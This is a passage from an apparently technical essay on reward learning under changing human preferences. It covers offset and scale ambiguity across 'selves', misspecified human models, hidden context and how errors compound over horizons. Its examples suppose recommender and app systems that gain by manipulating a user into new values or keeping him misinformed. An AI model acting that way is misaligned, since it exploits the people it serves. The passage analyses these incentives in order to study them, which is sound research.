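Most of these gaps do no harm when finding the best policy for one fixed reward function in the environment where the method learned it. The exception is noiseless comparisons of fragments, which in some environments don't determine whether a gamble is worth taking. But if an action's outcomes have different probabilities in another environment, a learned function that fits the original demonstrations perfectly can give that action any expected reward there. This result requires rewards that depend on the outcome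 as well as the action, so it doesn't apply to Bob, whose rewards depend only on what the system does.

### What goes wrong in a sum across selves

An unknown constant or scale does not change the order of the policies when there is one reward function and a fixed horizon $H$. But if there are several reward functions, each has its own unknown constant and scale, and these errors may not cancel.

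The procedure that Carroll and colleagues sketch for learning all of a person's possible reward functions has this problem. It groups people by cognitive state and runs reward learning on each group separately, so nothing ties one group's offset to another's. Training a single model that takes the cognitive state $\theta$ as an input would not help if people make each comparison while in a single state, because any function $c(\theta)$ could be added to the model's rewards without changing how well it fits the data.

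We saw earlier that subtracting 90 from both of influenced Bob's values makes inaction optimal at every horizon. So does subtracting 100, which leaves him with 0 for the content and -200 for inaction. No record of his choices could reveal either shift, because every choice keeps the same probability. In general, if we subtract $b$, influence stays ahead only when

$$b < 90 - \frac{110}{H-1},$$

which at a horizon of ten means that $b$ must be below about 78.

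A learning method has to set a zero point, and its designer may never have thought of this as a decision about Bob. The three conventions below, each applied to both selves, fit the same choices.

| Set to zero for each self | Natural Bob: inaction, content | Influenced Bob: inaction, content | Influence is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two values | 55, -55 | -100, 100 | From horizon 4 |
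| Value of inaction | 0, -110 | 0, 200 | From horizon 2 |
| Value of the content | 110, 0 | -200, 0 | Never |

All three would lead to the same recommended action if Bob never changed, but when he can change, the convention determines whether the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

Scale can also change the result. If both of influenced Bob's original values are divided by five, to 20 for the content and -20 for inaction, and his $\beta$ is multiplied by five, his choice probabilities stay the same, but influence first becomes optimal at horizon 13 instead of horizon 3. Dividing the original values by 20 gives 5 and -5, and inaction is then optimal at every horizon. A method that assumes one $\beta$ for both selves would infer values five times too small for influenced Bob if his true $\beta$ were a fifth of the assumed value.

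Potential shaping can lead to bad decisions even when the system has no influence on the person. Suppose the cyclist gets tired halfway to work whichever route she takes, and her rested and tired selves have the same reward function. The rested self judges the first leg and the tired self judges the second. A method might learn the original function for the rested self and the shaped one for the tired self, each of which predicts that self's choices perfectly. The bridge route then totals 0, because neither estimate includes the pleasure of the bridge on the leg that estimate is used for. The tunnel route still totals 8.5, so the system sends her through the tunnel, which both selves like less. If the two estimates were swapped, the bridge route would total 18, twice its true value.

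Offsets that are the same in every situation cancel if no policy affects how long each self is in charge. Shaping produces offsets that vary between situations, so they may not cancel even then, because a policy can affect which situations the person encounters.

These examples also make it hard to say how close an estimate is to the truth. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out that two reward functions can rank all policies identically and be numerically very far apart, or rank them in opposite orders and be very close. Measuring the distance after removing each function's offset and scale works for one self, but both versions of influenced Bob, the one with 100 and -100 and the one with 0 and -200, would then count as perfect estimates of each other.

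### One preference relation at a time

A theorem in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) seems to remove the unknown offset. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward, and the paper works out which conditions preferences must meet for this to be true. It starts from a single preference relation that ranks gambles over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions.

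Four of the five axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility. Given any two gambles, one must be preferred or the two must be equally good. Preferences must not be circular. Mixing the same third gamble into two gambles, in the same proportion, must not reverse the preference between them. And if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C must be exactly as good as B. Preferences that meet these conditions have a utility function whose unit and zero are arbitrary.

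Such preferences also contain information about the size of differences in value. If someone is indifferent between a coin toss over A and D and a coin toss over B and C, then A exceeds B by as much as C exceeds D. The fifth axiom uses this to constrain preferences over time, requiring that putting the same step $t$ before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a discount factor $\gamma(t)$. For example, if someone has an equal chance of a concert or a dental appointment, and a tram ride would precede only one of them, a discount factor of 1 for the ride means they don't care which.

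Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms hold exactly when there is a reward function $r$ such that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h), \qquad u(\text{empty history}) = 0,$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with step $t$ in front. The function $r$ is unique except for a positive scale factor. The offset is no longer free because the relation also ranks histories of different lengths, including the empty one, and the reward for a step is how much better it is than nothing.

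For Bob, we would have to apply the theorem twice. Natural Bob's preferences determine one reward function and influenced Bob's determine another, each with its own free scale. The axioms constrain each preference relation separately but don't constrain how the two fit together. Each function also has its zero at the empty history, but we would need a further assumption to conclude that the empty history is equally good for both.

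The theorem would give one reward function with one scale if a single preference relation covered Bob's whole life, including its changes, but somebody has to hold those preferences. If natural Bob holds them, the result is his reward function, and influenced Bob may rank the same lives differently. Bowling and colleagues also extend the theorem to a designer who ranks the histories on behalf of a separate agent. The rewards would then express the designer's view of Bob's life, which is not what the real-time objective was supposed to add up.

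The fifth axiom may fail too. The paper discusses someone who wants to take a different action in each of two states, so that the best second action depends on the first. Rewards that depend on only one step at a time can't represent this preference. A man who wants to keep his convictions, whatever they are, has similar preferences. Including enough of the past in each observation can repair such cases, but the reward for a step is then no longer a judgement of that step alone.

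### People who are still finding out what they like

The results so far assume that the person knows what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies someone who is still finding out, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The viewer learns from the rewards she receives. A predictor sees only her choices and tries to infer her reward function, which does not change as she learns.

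The paper considers two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner may make any mistakes at the start, provided that her average shortfall per step, compared with always taking the best action, tends to zero. In the version with a single recurring choice, a very simple predictor does well by predicting that her last choice is best. If her total shortfall over $T$ steps is at most $f(T)$, following these predictions gives a total shortfall of at most $f(T)+1$.

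The predictor can't learn much else. For any prediction method, there is a no-regret learner for whom the total error in the estimated rewards grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the average error never vanishes. This is because once the viewer has settled on thrillers, her choices look the same whether she finds comedies slightly worse or unbearable. In Bob's case, the predictor would know which option each self prefers but not whether natural Bob's objection is worth -100 or -1.

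A Boltzmann-rational learner reveals more because she keeps choosing worse options now and then. She chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta \hat R_t(a)}$, where $\hat R_t$ is her current estimate of the rewards, which approaches the truth over time. The predictor can count how often she has taken each action and find the rewards that would produce those frequencies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a guarantee on the largest error in any action's estimated reward. In environments with several states, the guarantee covers the value of an action including its later consequences, with less weight on states she rarely visits. They conjecture, but do not prove, a guarantee that the predictor will match her best action.

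The positive result requires the predictor to have the right $\beta$ and to know in advance the sum of all the actions' rewards, which supplies the offset. Natural Bob's two values add up to -90 and influenced Bob's add up to 0, but a predictor could not infer those sums from any record of choices. A predictor that assumed both sums were 0 would return the numbers in the first row of the table of conventions.

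The counting method also relies on the reward function staying fixed. If Bob spent fifty steps in each state and each self chose his own favourite 90% of the time, he would choose the two options equally often overall. Anyone using the method would infer that he was indifferent between them, even though each self had a preference.

### What richer data would add

A defender of the real-time sum can reply that all this is a reason to collect better feedback. For the offset within one self, the reply is right. A method can ask the person to compare a single step with no step at all. If $P$ is the probability that they choose the step, and no step has a value of zero, then

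$$R(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

For example, if $\beta$ is 0.04 and natural Bob chooses a step of inaction over nothing 60% of the time, his reward for inaction is about 10. This is why, in the results of Skalse and colleagues, comparisons of fragments determine the reward function exactly. They fix the zero and also rule out potential shaping. "Nothing" could still serve as a common zero only if both Bobs meant the same thing by it.

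Combining different kinds of feedback can also help. Exact totals for whole trajectories leave some potential shaping undetermined but determine how reward is divided among an action's reachable outcomes. The values of individual actions determine the shaping but not the division, so using both leaves less undetermined than using either alone. The paper warns that most sources of feedback have similar gaps within one environment and suggests observing people in several. A person's choices between gambles are also useful if the person never makes a mistake.

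Feedback still can't determine the scale of one self's rewards relative to another's. If a method fits every choice that both Bobs make, including choices between a step and nothing, it will fit them just as well if we halve all of influenced Bob's rewards and double his $\beta$. Knowing his $\beta$ would fix the scale, but $\beta$ is a number per unit of reward. Claiming that both Bobs have the same $\beta$ therefore means claiming that a unit of reward makes each of them equally consistent, which separate records of their choices can't test. That claim may be reasonable for someone before and after breakfast, but it is harder to defend for Bob, who may well have become more decisive when he became a conspiracy theorist.

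## Proofs and tests of wrong assumptions about human behaviour

Suppose a chess beginner falls into the same trap in 80% of his games. Under the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 1$, someone who chooses one move over another 80% of the time values it more by $\ln 4$, or about 1.4. Anyone who uses this model to infer the beginner's reward will conclude that he wants to fall into the trap. More games will shrink the statistical uncertainty around this conclusion but won't correct it, because the model leaves out his ignorance. Unlike the feedback in the previous section, which left several answers open, his games lead to a single wrong answer.

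Boltzmann rationality allows only for mistakes that become rarer the more reward they lose, and these average out over many choices. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case with two options. Under either model, a mistake that someone makes more often than not cannot be distinguished from a preference.

### Beliefs, appetites and moods

False beliefs, like hunger, affect learned rewards. Suppose a man takes the 7:40 train to work until a neighbour tells him, wrongly, that it no longer stops at his station, so he starts booking taxis. A method that assumes he is fully informed will infer that he suddenly dislikes the train, although he would go back to it if somebody corrected him. A taxi app that added up the learned rewards would count each ride as a benefit to him and would gain from keeping him misinformed.

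One solution is to treat beliefs as part of the ordinary state, so that changing a belief no longer counts as changing the reward. Carroll and colleagues think this is usually right, but point out that it still requires a value judgement. The designer would probably want to judge each step as the man would if his beliefs were correct, because otherwise the system could increase its total reward by deceiving him. Appetites are harder to classify, and economists have long disagreed about whether a passing appetite is a change of taste.

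### Explaining the bias away

If nobody can write down a correct model of people's biases, a natural alternative is to learn the biases from behaviour as well. Carroll and colleagues cite a proof that this is impossible in general. The proof is by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe a person as a reward function together with a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into behaviour. An observer sees only what the two produce together. Here are two accounts of a woman who eats a donut whenever someone offers her one:

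- She values the donut at 1 and refusing it at 0, and she picks the option she values most.
- She values the donut at -1 and refusing it at 0, and she picks the option she values least.

Both accounts predict every donut she will ever eat, and the same reversal works for any reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that it doesn't help to prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well, as scientists often do. The two accounts above are about equally simple. A third, in which she values nothing and just eats what is in front of her, is arguably simpler than either. An accurate account of a real person, with her values and all her weaknesses, would be longer than any of them. To find her goals, we need an assumption about what counts as a mistake, and we can't get it from her behaviour. If she says afterwards that she wishes she hadn't eaten the donut, that is more behaviour,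 and it is evidence of a mistake only if we assume that her regret reflects her goals better than her eating did.

Bob's case has the same problem. His conversion may have changed his rewards to 100 for the content and -100 for inaction. Or he may still value inaction at 10 and the content at -100, but now compulsively seek out what he values least and praise it to anyone who asks. At a horizon of ten, constant influence totals 800 under the first explanation and -1,000 under the second, while constant inaction totals 100 under both. Everything Bob does and says fits both explanations, so choosing between them requires a further assumption.

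Some such assumptions can still be better than others under the theorem. For example, it is reasonable to assume that people seldom pursue what they hate. But that assumption is weakest in cases like addiction and manipulation, where we most want to know whether someone's values have changed.

### Ideal conditions and the "true reward function"

Besides the ideal observer, Carroll and colleagues cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to follow what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. They also cite the philosopher Richard Brandt, whose ideal judge is fully informed, imaginative, impartial and calm.

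Even if someone could put Bob in such a condition, the idealised Bob would be another self with another reward function, judging Bob's whole life from outside it. His judgement might be better than the real-time sum, but it would not measure that sum more accurately, because the sum adds up the judgements that natural and influenced Bob actually make.

This is part of a wider dispute about what a "true reward function" would be. Carroll and colleagues mainly use the phrase to mean what a person would want the system to optimise in aggregate across all of that person's selves. Such a function exists only if there is one correct way to combine the selves, and their comparison of objectives led them to doubt that there is. They also mention a view, which they attribute to Jon Elster and describe as contested, that having changing preferences is itself irrational. If that view is right, influenced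 Bob's enthusiasm may be another bias to remove, which may leave only one self's rewards to add up.

The accuracy condition assumes only that each cognitive state has a true reward function and that these functions share a common scale. An optimist could hope that the error in learned functions will become too small to matter, even if methods never find the true functions exactly, but Carroll and colleagues say they know of no convincing proposal for achieving this. Their judgement is about the methods available in 2024 and is weaker than a proof of impossibility.

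### Small errors in the model of the person

A model of human behaviour that is almost right can still give very wrong rewards. Suppose a woman's attention lapses in one choice out of every hundred, and she then picks the option she likes less, however much is at stake. She will choose A over B 99% of the time whether she prefers it by 20 units or by 200. A method that assumes the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 1$ will infer a difference of $\ln 99$, or about 4.6, in both cases. The error in the inferred difference therefore has no upper limit, even though the model is wrong about only 1% of her choices.

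Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small departures from the assumed human model can make the error in the inferred reward arbitrarily large if they occur in the worst places. But they also prove that the reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model if the logarithm of the choice probabilities is a suitably concave function of the rewards.

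Raising the difference between two rewards from 0 to 1 raises the probability of choosing the better option from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 10 to 11 adds only about 0.003 percentage points. When the probability is already that close to 100%, a tiny error in it corresponds to a large error in the reward. This kind of guarantee is therefore most useful for mild preferences, and natural Bob's objection is strong.

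A standard remedy is to include random answers in the model. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, note that an influential method from 2017 assumed that 10% of answers were random, and that its developers did not explain how they chose that figure. In some of their own tests, Knox and colleagues fit the rate to the data. But a single rate may not suit every state. If the woman's attention lapses in 5% of choices when she is tired, a method that ignores lapses will estimate her strong preferences at about 2.9 when she is tired and 4.6 when she is rested, even if they are equally strong, so her tired self will count for less in the sum.

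In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate study when a wrong model of a person's behaviour still leads to correct conclusions. For Boltzmann rationality, this depends on which conclusion is needed. The method can find the optimal actions if the person chooses the best action more often than any other. The woman with lapses meets this condition, but the chess beginner doesn't. To rank all policies correctly, the method also needs to learn how much better some actions are than others, and then it can tolerate little beyond a wrong value of $\beta$. Adding up rewards across selves is more demanding still, because even a wrong $\beta$ causes errors. Skalse and Abate also find that the standard models can't tolerate a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how the environment works, so a person with false beliefs about the environment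 is a problem for all of them.

### Judging by reward or by regret

Some methods learn from people's comparisons of short clips of behaviour, usually on the assumption that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards, called its partial return. For example, two clips might each show a van driving two blocks, with a reward of -1 per block. The first van drives towards its destination and the second drives away from it. Both clips have a partial return of -2, so the usual model predicts that people will be indifferent, though most of us would prefer the first.

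Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain results, the regret of a clip that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_T$ is

$$V^*(s_0) - \left(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V^*(s_T)\right),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the total reward that the best policy would collect from $s$ onwards. The van that drives towards its destination has a regret of 0. The other has a regret of 4, because it has wasted two blocks and must drive them again. With a Bradley-Terry model based on regret, people would prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

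To test the two models, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move usually cost a dollar or two. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

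Knox and colleagues measured how well the partial return and regret models predicted preferences that they had held back, using a loss for which lower is better. Guessing scored 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57, which means they gave people's actual answers a typical probability of about 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret did better, but neither model predicted these people well. Knox and colleagues also found that, among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people's answers still depended on how promising the clips' starting and final positions were.

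The researchers then trained policies on the learned rewards. With sets of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both models always produced near-optimal driving, but the researchers had collected some of the data specifically to help the partial return model. Without those data, the partial return model did worse than driving at random.

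The study is good evidence that people consider more than the rewards within a clip. It is weaker evidence about learning what people value, because participants judged payoffs that the researchers had taught them. The researchers also used only one task and deliberately made its best route hard to work out, which puts the regret model at some disadvantage.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why a poor model of people's judgements led to good driving. If people judge by regret and the method assumes partial return, the method learns each action's advantage, which is how much worse the action is than the best one available. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0. Using advantages as rewards is a form of potential shaping, so it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Errors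 in the learned advantages can still do harm. For example, if the learned advantages along a route that returns to its starting point add up to more than 0, the van gains by driving round it forever.

Even perfectly learned advantages can change the result when a method adds them up across different selves as if they were rewards. Natural Bob's advantages are 0 for inaction and -110 for the content, and influenced Bob's are 0 for the content and -200 for inaction. Constant influence therefore totals -110 and inaction totals 0 at every horizon, so the system leaves Bob alone. That may be the better outcome, but it occurs only because each self's favourite action gets the same score, as under the equal-range rule. Here that scoring comes from a mistaken assumption about how people compare clips, not from a designer's choice.

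### What people expect to happen next

The regret model has its own weakness because it assumes that people know the best behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a robot looking for treasure that lies to its right in a row of cells. In one clip the robot takes one step left, and in the other it takes two steps towards the treasure. Someone who wrongly thinks that the left edge leads round to the right-hand side will prefer the step left. If the method assumes that this person knows there is no such shortcut, it will infer that they place a high value on going left.

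Marklund and Van Roy propose that people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T),$$

where $V(s_T)$ is how well the person expects things to go afterwards, rightly or wrongly. The method learns $r$ and $V$ together, so the false belief about the shortcut ends up in $V$ and the goal stays in $r$. The table gives their results for when unlimited choices are enough to recover the person's goals. In the two regret rows, the method knows how the environment really works.

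| How the person judges clips | Method assumes partial return | Method assumes regret | Method assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption of the three, but it fails when people judge by regret and have false beliefs. The experiments with people who played the delivery game don't rule out this case.

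Marklund and Van Roy tested their method on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach a corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. The method recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At ten seconds per comparison, a real person would need more than 40 hours, and their cognitive state would have to stay the same throughout. Learning was faster when the two clips being compared ended in the same place, because the person's expectations then cancelled out.

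False beliefs also affect the recovered rewards. The proof that motivates the method measures the reward for each step relative to the average reward that the person expects in future. This adds an offset, which can differ between two selves who expect different futures. Suppose natural Bob expects the system to leave him alone, so his average is 10 and his relative rewards are 0 for inaction and -110 for the content. If influenced Bob expects the content to continue, his average is 100 and his relative rewards are -200 for inaction and 0 for the content. The sum then favours inaction at every horizon. If he fears that the content is about to stop for good, his average is -100 and his relative rewards are 0 for inaction and 200 for the content. This change in expectation alone makes influence optimal from a horizon of two.

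### Feedback pooled across states

Many systems don't know what state a person is in when they give feedback. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) call anything that affects feedback but is missing from the data "hidden context". *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) reports that Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard reward learning with hidden context ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count. The rule scores an option by how often people choose it over the alternatives, and it can't account for how much they care.

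Aouad and colleagues illustrate the problem with two groups of users, but it also arises for one person at different times. Suppose that on 70% of days a woman prefers loud music to quiet music by 1 unit. On the other 30% she has a migraine and prefers quiet music by 10 units. On average, she prefers quiet music by 2.3 units. With $\beta = 1$, she chooses loud music 73% of the time on days without a migraine and almost never on days with one, or 51% of the time overall. A system that pools her choices will infer that she slightly prefers loud music, and will play it during her migraines.

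This happens because someone with a strong preference nearly always makes the same choice. For a simple class of reward functions and comparisons, Aouad and colleagues show that the pooled estimate is an average of users' rewards, weighted by the variance of each user's choices. In the music example, that variance is about 0.2 on a good day and 0.00005 on a migraine day, so the states in which she cares most get almost no weight.

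The sign estimator, a proposed alternative to the standard method, looks only for the reward function that agrees with as many choices as possible. It provably recovers the correct order of the average rewards if people's differences from the average are symmetric, meaning that a deviation in one direction is as common as an equal one in the other. The test used 200 simulated people based on the survey answers of real Americans, and a language model predicted their choices. Although the simulated people didn't meet the symmetry condition, the sign estimator disagreed with the group's true average preference in about 8% of comparisons, compared with about 12% for the standard method.

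The woman with migraines doesn't meet it either. She chooses loud music 51% of the time, so the sign estimator would also play it to her. The average is meaningful only because the model assumes that everyone has the same amount of noise and the same zero point, and that comparability was in doubt for Bob. Even a perfect average would not be the real-time sum, which would use her migraine rewards on migraine days and her ordinary rewards on other days.

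Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of possible scores for each option, so that hidden context shows up as a wide spread. For this woman, the spread would show that the system's single score for loud music was unreliable, but not which days were the bad ones.

### Biases that change with the person

A bias does less damage to comparisons across time if it stays the same. Suppose a man gets 12 units of value from reading an article and -5 from watching a sensational video, whether he is rested or tired. The video is hard to resist, so a method overestimates its value by 15 in both states and puts it at 10. The estimates for the video are still correctly equal across the two states, and the article still ranks higher.

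Now suppose that the video is harder to resist when he is tired, and that the method overestimates its value by 30 in that state, putting it at 25. A system that can keep him up late will estimate that ten videos are worth 250 to him and ten articles 120, when the true totals are -50 and 120. The error now gives the system an incentive to make him tired. A constant bias can also do harm. If it were 20 in both states, the method would put the video at 15 and rank it above the article every time, but the system would still have no incentive to make him tired.

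The most hopeful reply is that a system could learn these biases from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They trained a neural network to imitate the planner of a simulated demonstrator with biases such as short-sightedness, then used the network to infer the demonstrator's rewards. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they either gave the network some tasks in which the rewards were already known or assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal.

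Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network only approximated a planner, and this approximation reduced accuracy by more than learning the planner improved it. Better networks might reduce that loss. The approach also assumes the demonstrator has the same biases in every task, so for someone whose biases change with their cognitive state, it would need tasks with known rewards in each state. For Bob, that means finding choices where we already know what he wants after his conversion, without relying on anything he has said or done since.

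## How estimation error adds up over timesteps

Even if the two Bobs share a scale and a learning method estimates each of their rewards with only a small error, the total error can be large when the system adds up many estimates. Its size depends on whether the errors repeat, whether they are the same for every self, and how well the system predicts how the person will change.

### The basic bound

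Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected sum of real-time rewards under a policy $\pi$, and $\hat J(\pi)$ the estimated sum. Assume for now that the system predicts the person's changes perfectly, and that every estimated reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, in every situation and cognitive state. Each of the $H$ steps then adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, so

$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \le H\varepsilon.$$

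Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest true total and $\hat\pi$ the one with the highest estimated total. The regret, meaning the true reward lost by following $\hat\pi$, is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = [J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)] + [\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)] + [\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)] \le 2H\varepsilon.$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest estimate, and each of the other two is at most $H\varepsilon$. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses the same three-part argument. The argument also shows that the estimates are "sufficiently correct" to rank any two policies whose true totals differ by more than $2H\varepsilon$.

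The loss can come close to this bound. Suppose a listener values jazz at 5.9 per song and folk at 5, but a music player estimates jazz at 5.4 and folk at 5.5, so both estimates are off by 0.5. The player chooses folk, and the listener loses 0.9 per song however long the session lasts. Over a hundred songs, the total loss is 90, compared with a bound of 100.

The value of $\varepsilon$ must also cover errors in each self's offset and scale, and choices made within a single cognitive state can't bound those errors.

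### Errors in predicting how the person will change

A mistake about how someone will change this week also affects the predictions for every later week. Suppose that at each step the system's probabilities for the next situation and cognitive state are wrong by at most $p$, and that the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward is $D$. After $t$ steps the predicted probabilities can be wrong by up to $tp$, which puts the expected reward at that step out by up to $Dtp$. Adding this up over the steps gives

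$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \le H\varepsilon + Dp\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}.$$

The regret is again at most twice the right-hand side. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same quadratic growth when later rewards are discounted, and cites it as the reason some methods plan fewer than ten steps ahead in a learned model.

For example, suppose a weekly language lesson is worth 10 to a woman as long as she is interested. Each week there is a 2% chance that she will lose interest for good, after which the lessons are worth nothing to her. Her tutoring app assumes that she will stay interested. The table compares the app's overestimate of her total with the quadratic bound and with the effect of a plain reward error of 0.2 a week (2% of 10).

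| Weeks | Error from ignoring the 2% chance | Quadratic bound | Error if every reward is 0.2 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 9 | 2 |
| 20 | 34 | 38 | 4 |
| 50 | 182 | 245 | 10 |
| 100 | 566 | 990 | 20 |
| 200 | 1,509 | 3,980 | 40 |

Doubling the horizon from 10 to 20 weeks makes the error about four times as large. Over 200 weeks, though, the quadratic bound is nearly 4,000, even though the lessons could never be worth more than 2,000 in total. Lobel and Parr explain that the usual proof treats the prediction as going newly wrong by the full amount at every step, which soon adds up to more than 100% of the probability. They track the part of the prediction that is still right, which shrinks by a factor of at most $1-p$ per step. In the notation used here, the second term of the bound becomes

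$$D\left(H - \frac{1-(1-p)^H}{p}\right)$$

when the rewards themselves are correct. This matches the app's error exactly, and Lobel and Parr use a similar two-state example to prove that their bound can't be improved. The error therefore grows with the square of the horizon at first and roughly in proportion to it later.

The app's error builds up because the woman never regains her interest. If a dull week made her lose interest only until the next week, the error would grow in proportion to the horizon from the start. Bob's case works this way because the system's latest action fully determines his cognitive state. Quadratic growth is a problem mainly for lasting changes, such as a change of values.

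One way to keep errors from adding up is to predict totals directly instead of simulating each step. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) compares the two approaches for agents that choose among candidate actions by their final result. If a model predicts each candidate's value to within $\varepsilon$, the regret is at most $2\varepsilon$, regardless of the number of steps. But such a model has to learn from examples of true totals, and no single self could supply one for the real-time sum, because each self judges only its own steps.

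### Errors that average out and errors that repeat

The total error can reach the bound $H\varepsilon$ only if the errors at every step have the same sign. If the errors are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, they partly cancel, and their total has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{H}$. With $\sigma = 5$ and a hundred steps, that is 50, compared with a total of 500 if every error were 5 in the same direction. Independent errors would be a reasonable model for a chatbot whose developers add up the ratings users give after each reply, if the only errors were users' occasional slips.

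A learned reward function behaves differently, because it gives the same wrong number each time the same situation returns. If a policy visits $m$ situations equally often, and the estimates for them have independent errors, the standard deviation of the total is

$$\frac{H\sigma}{\sqrt m}.$$

Over a hundred steps, the typical error in the total is 50 if every situation is new, 250 if there are four situations and 500 if there is only one. Constant influence is close to the one-situation case because it uses influenced Bob's value for the content on every step but the first. An error of 5 in that value becomes an error of $5(H-1)$ in the total.

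An error can also be common to everything a person judges in one cognitive state, for instance if people give higher ratings when they are in a good mood. Suppose that the estimate in state $\theta$ is too high by a constant $b_\theta$, and let $N_\theta(\pi)$ again be the expected number of steps that the person spends in that state under $\pi$. The error in comparing two policies is then

$$[\hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi')] - [J(\pi) - J(\pi')] = \sum_\theta b_\theta\,[N_\theta(\pi) - N_\theta(\pi')].$$

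This has the same form as the earlier result for selves with different offsets, since a constant bias is an error in the zero point.

Suppose that, over thirty days, Diana would be energised on 25 days if her personal trainer nudged her and on 10 if it left her alone, and tired on the rest. If the method overestimates her rewards by 8 whether she is energised or tired, both totals are 240 too high and the comparison is still correct. If it overestimates them by 8 only when she is energised, the comparison is off by $8 \times (25-10) = 120$ in favour of nudging. If it overestimates them by 8 when she is energised and 6 when she is tired, the error in favour of nudging is 30.

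With a fixed horizon, the error depends on how much the biases differ between states, and is at most $H$ times the difference between the largest and smallest bias. If every bias is between 49 and 51, the error in a comparison is at most $2H$, while the basic bound, with $\varepsilon = 51$, allows $102H$. A method that overestimates every reward by about the same amount can therefore be safer than one that is accurate in most states and wrong in one.

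### Longer horizons

Since all these errors grow with $H$, it is tempting to conclude that comparisons over long horizons must be less reliable. But the true difference between two policies can grow as well. In Bob's case, constant influence beats inaction by

$$[-100 + 100(H-1)] - 10H = 90H - 200.$$

Between horizons of 3 and 100, this gap rises from 70 to 8,800, about 126-fold, while the largest possible error, $2H\varepsilon$, rises only 33-fold. The order is easiest to get wrong at a horizon of two, where inaction leads by just 20. Beyond that, a longer horizon makes the estimated order more likely to match the true one, though matching it doesn't help if the true sum gives the wrong answer about Bob.

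A long horizon can lead to the wrong choice when the true gap between the options stays small. Suppose a puzzle app can show a woman a tutorial worth 30 to her on the first day. Afterwards she prefers a different type of puzzle, but enjoys it exactly as much as she would have enjoyed the old type, so the tutorial's total benefit is 30 at any horizon. If the app underestimates her enjoyment of the new type by 1 per day, starting on the second day, the total error exceeds 30 at any horizon longer than 31 days, and the app wrongly skips the tutorial.

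Over a long enough horizon $H$, the comparison depends on the size of the average true difference per step relative to the average error per step. Errors in predicting a lasting change are an exception at moderate horizons, because they can grow with $H^2$ while the true gap grows only in proportion to $H$.

### Why optimisation picks out overestimates

A system that chooses the policy with the highest estimate will tend to choose one whose estimate is too high. Let $e(\pi) = \hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)$ be the error in a policy's total. Rearranging the derivation of the basic bound gives

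$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le e(\hat\pi) - e(\pi^*).$$

Whenever the system chooses a policy that is worse for the person than the best one, it has overestimated the chosen policy's value relative to the best policy's by at least the difference in their true values.

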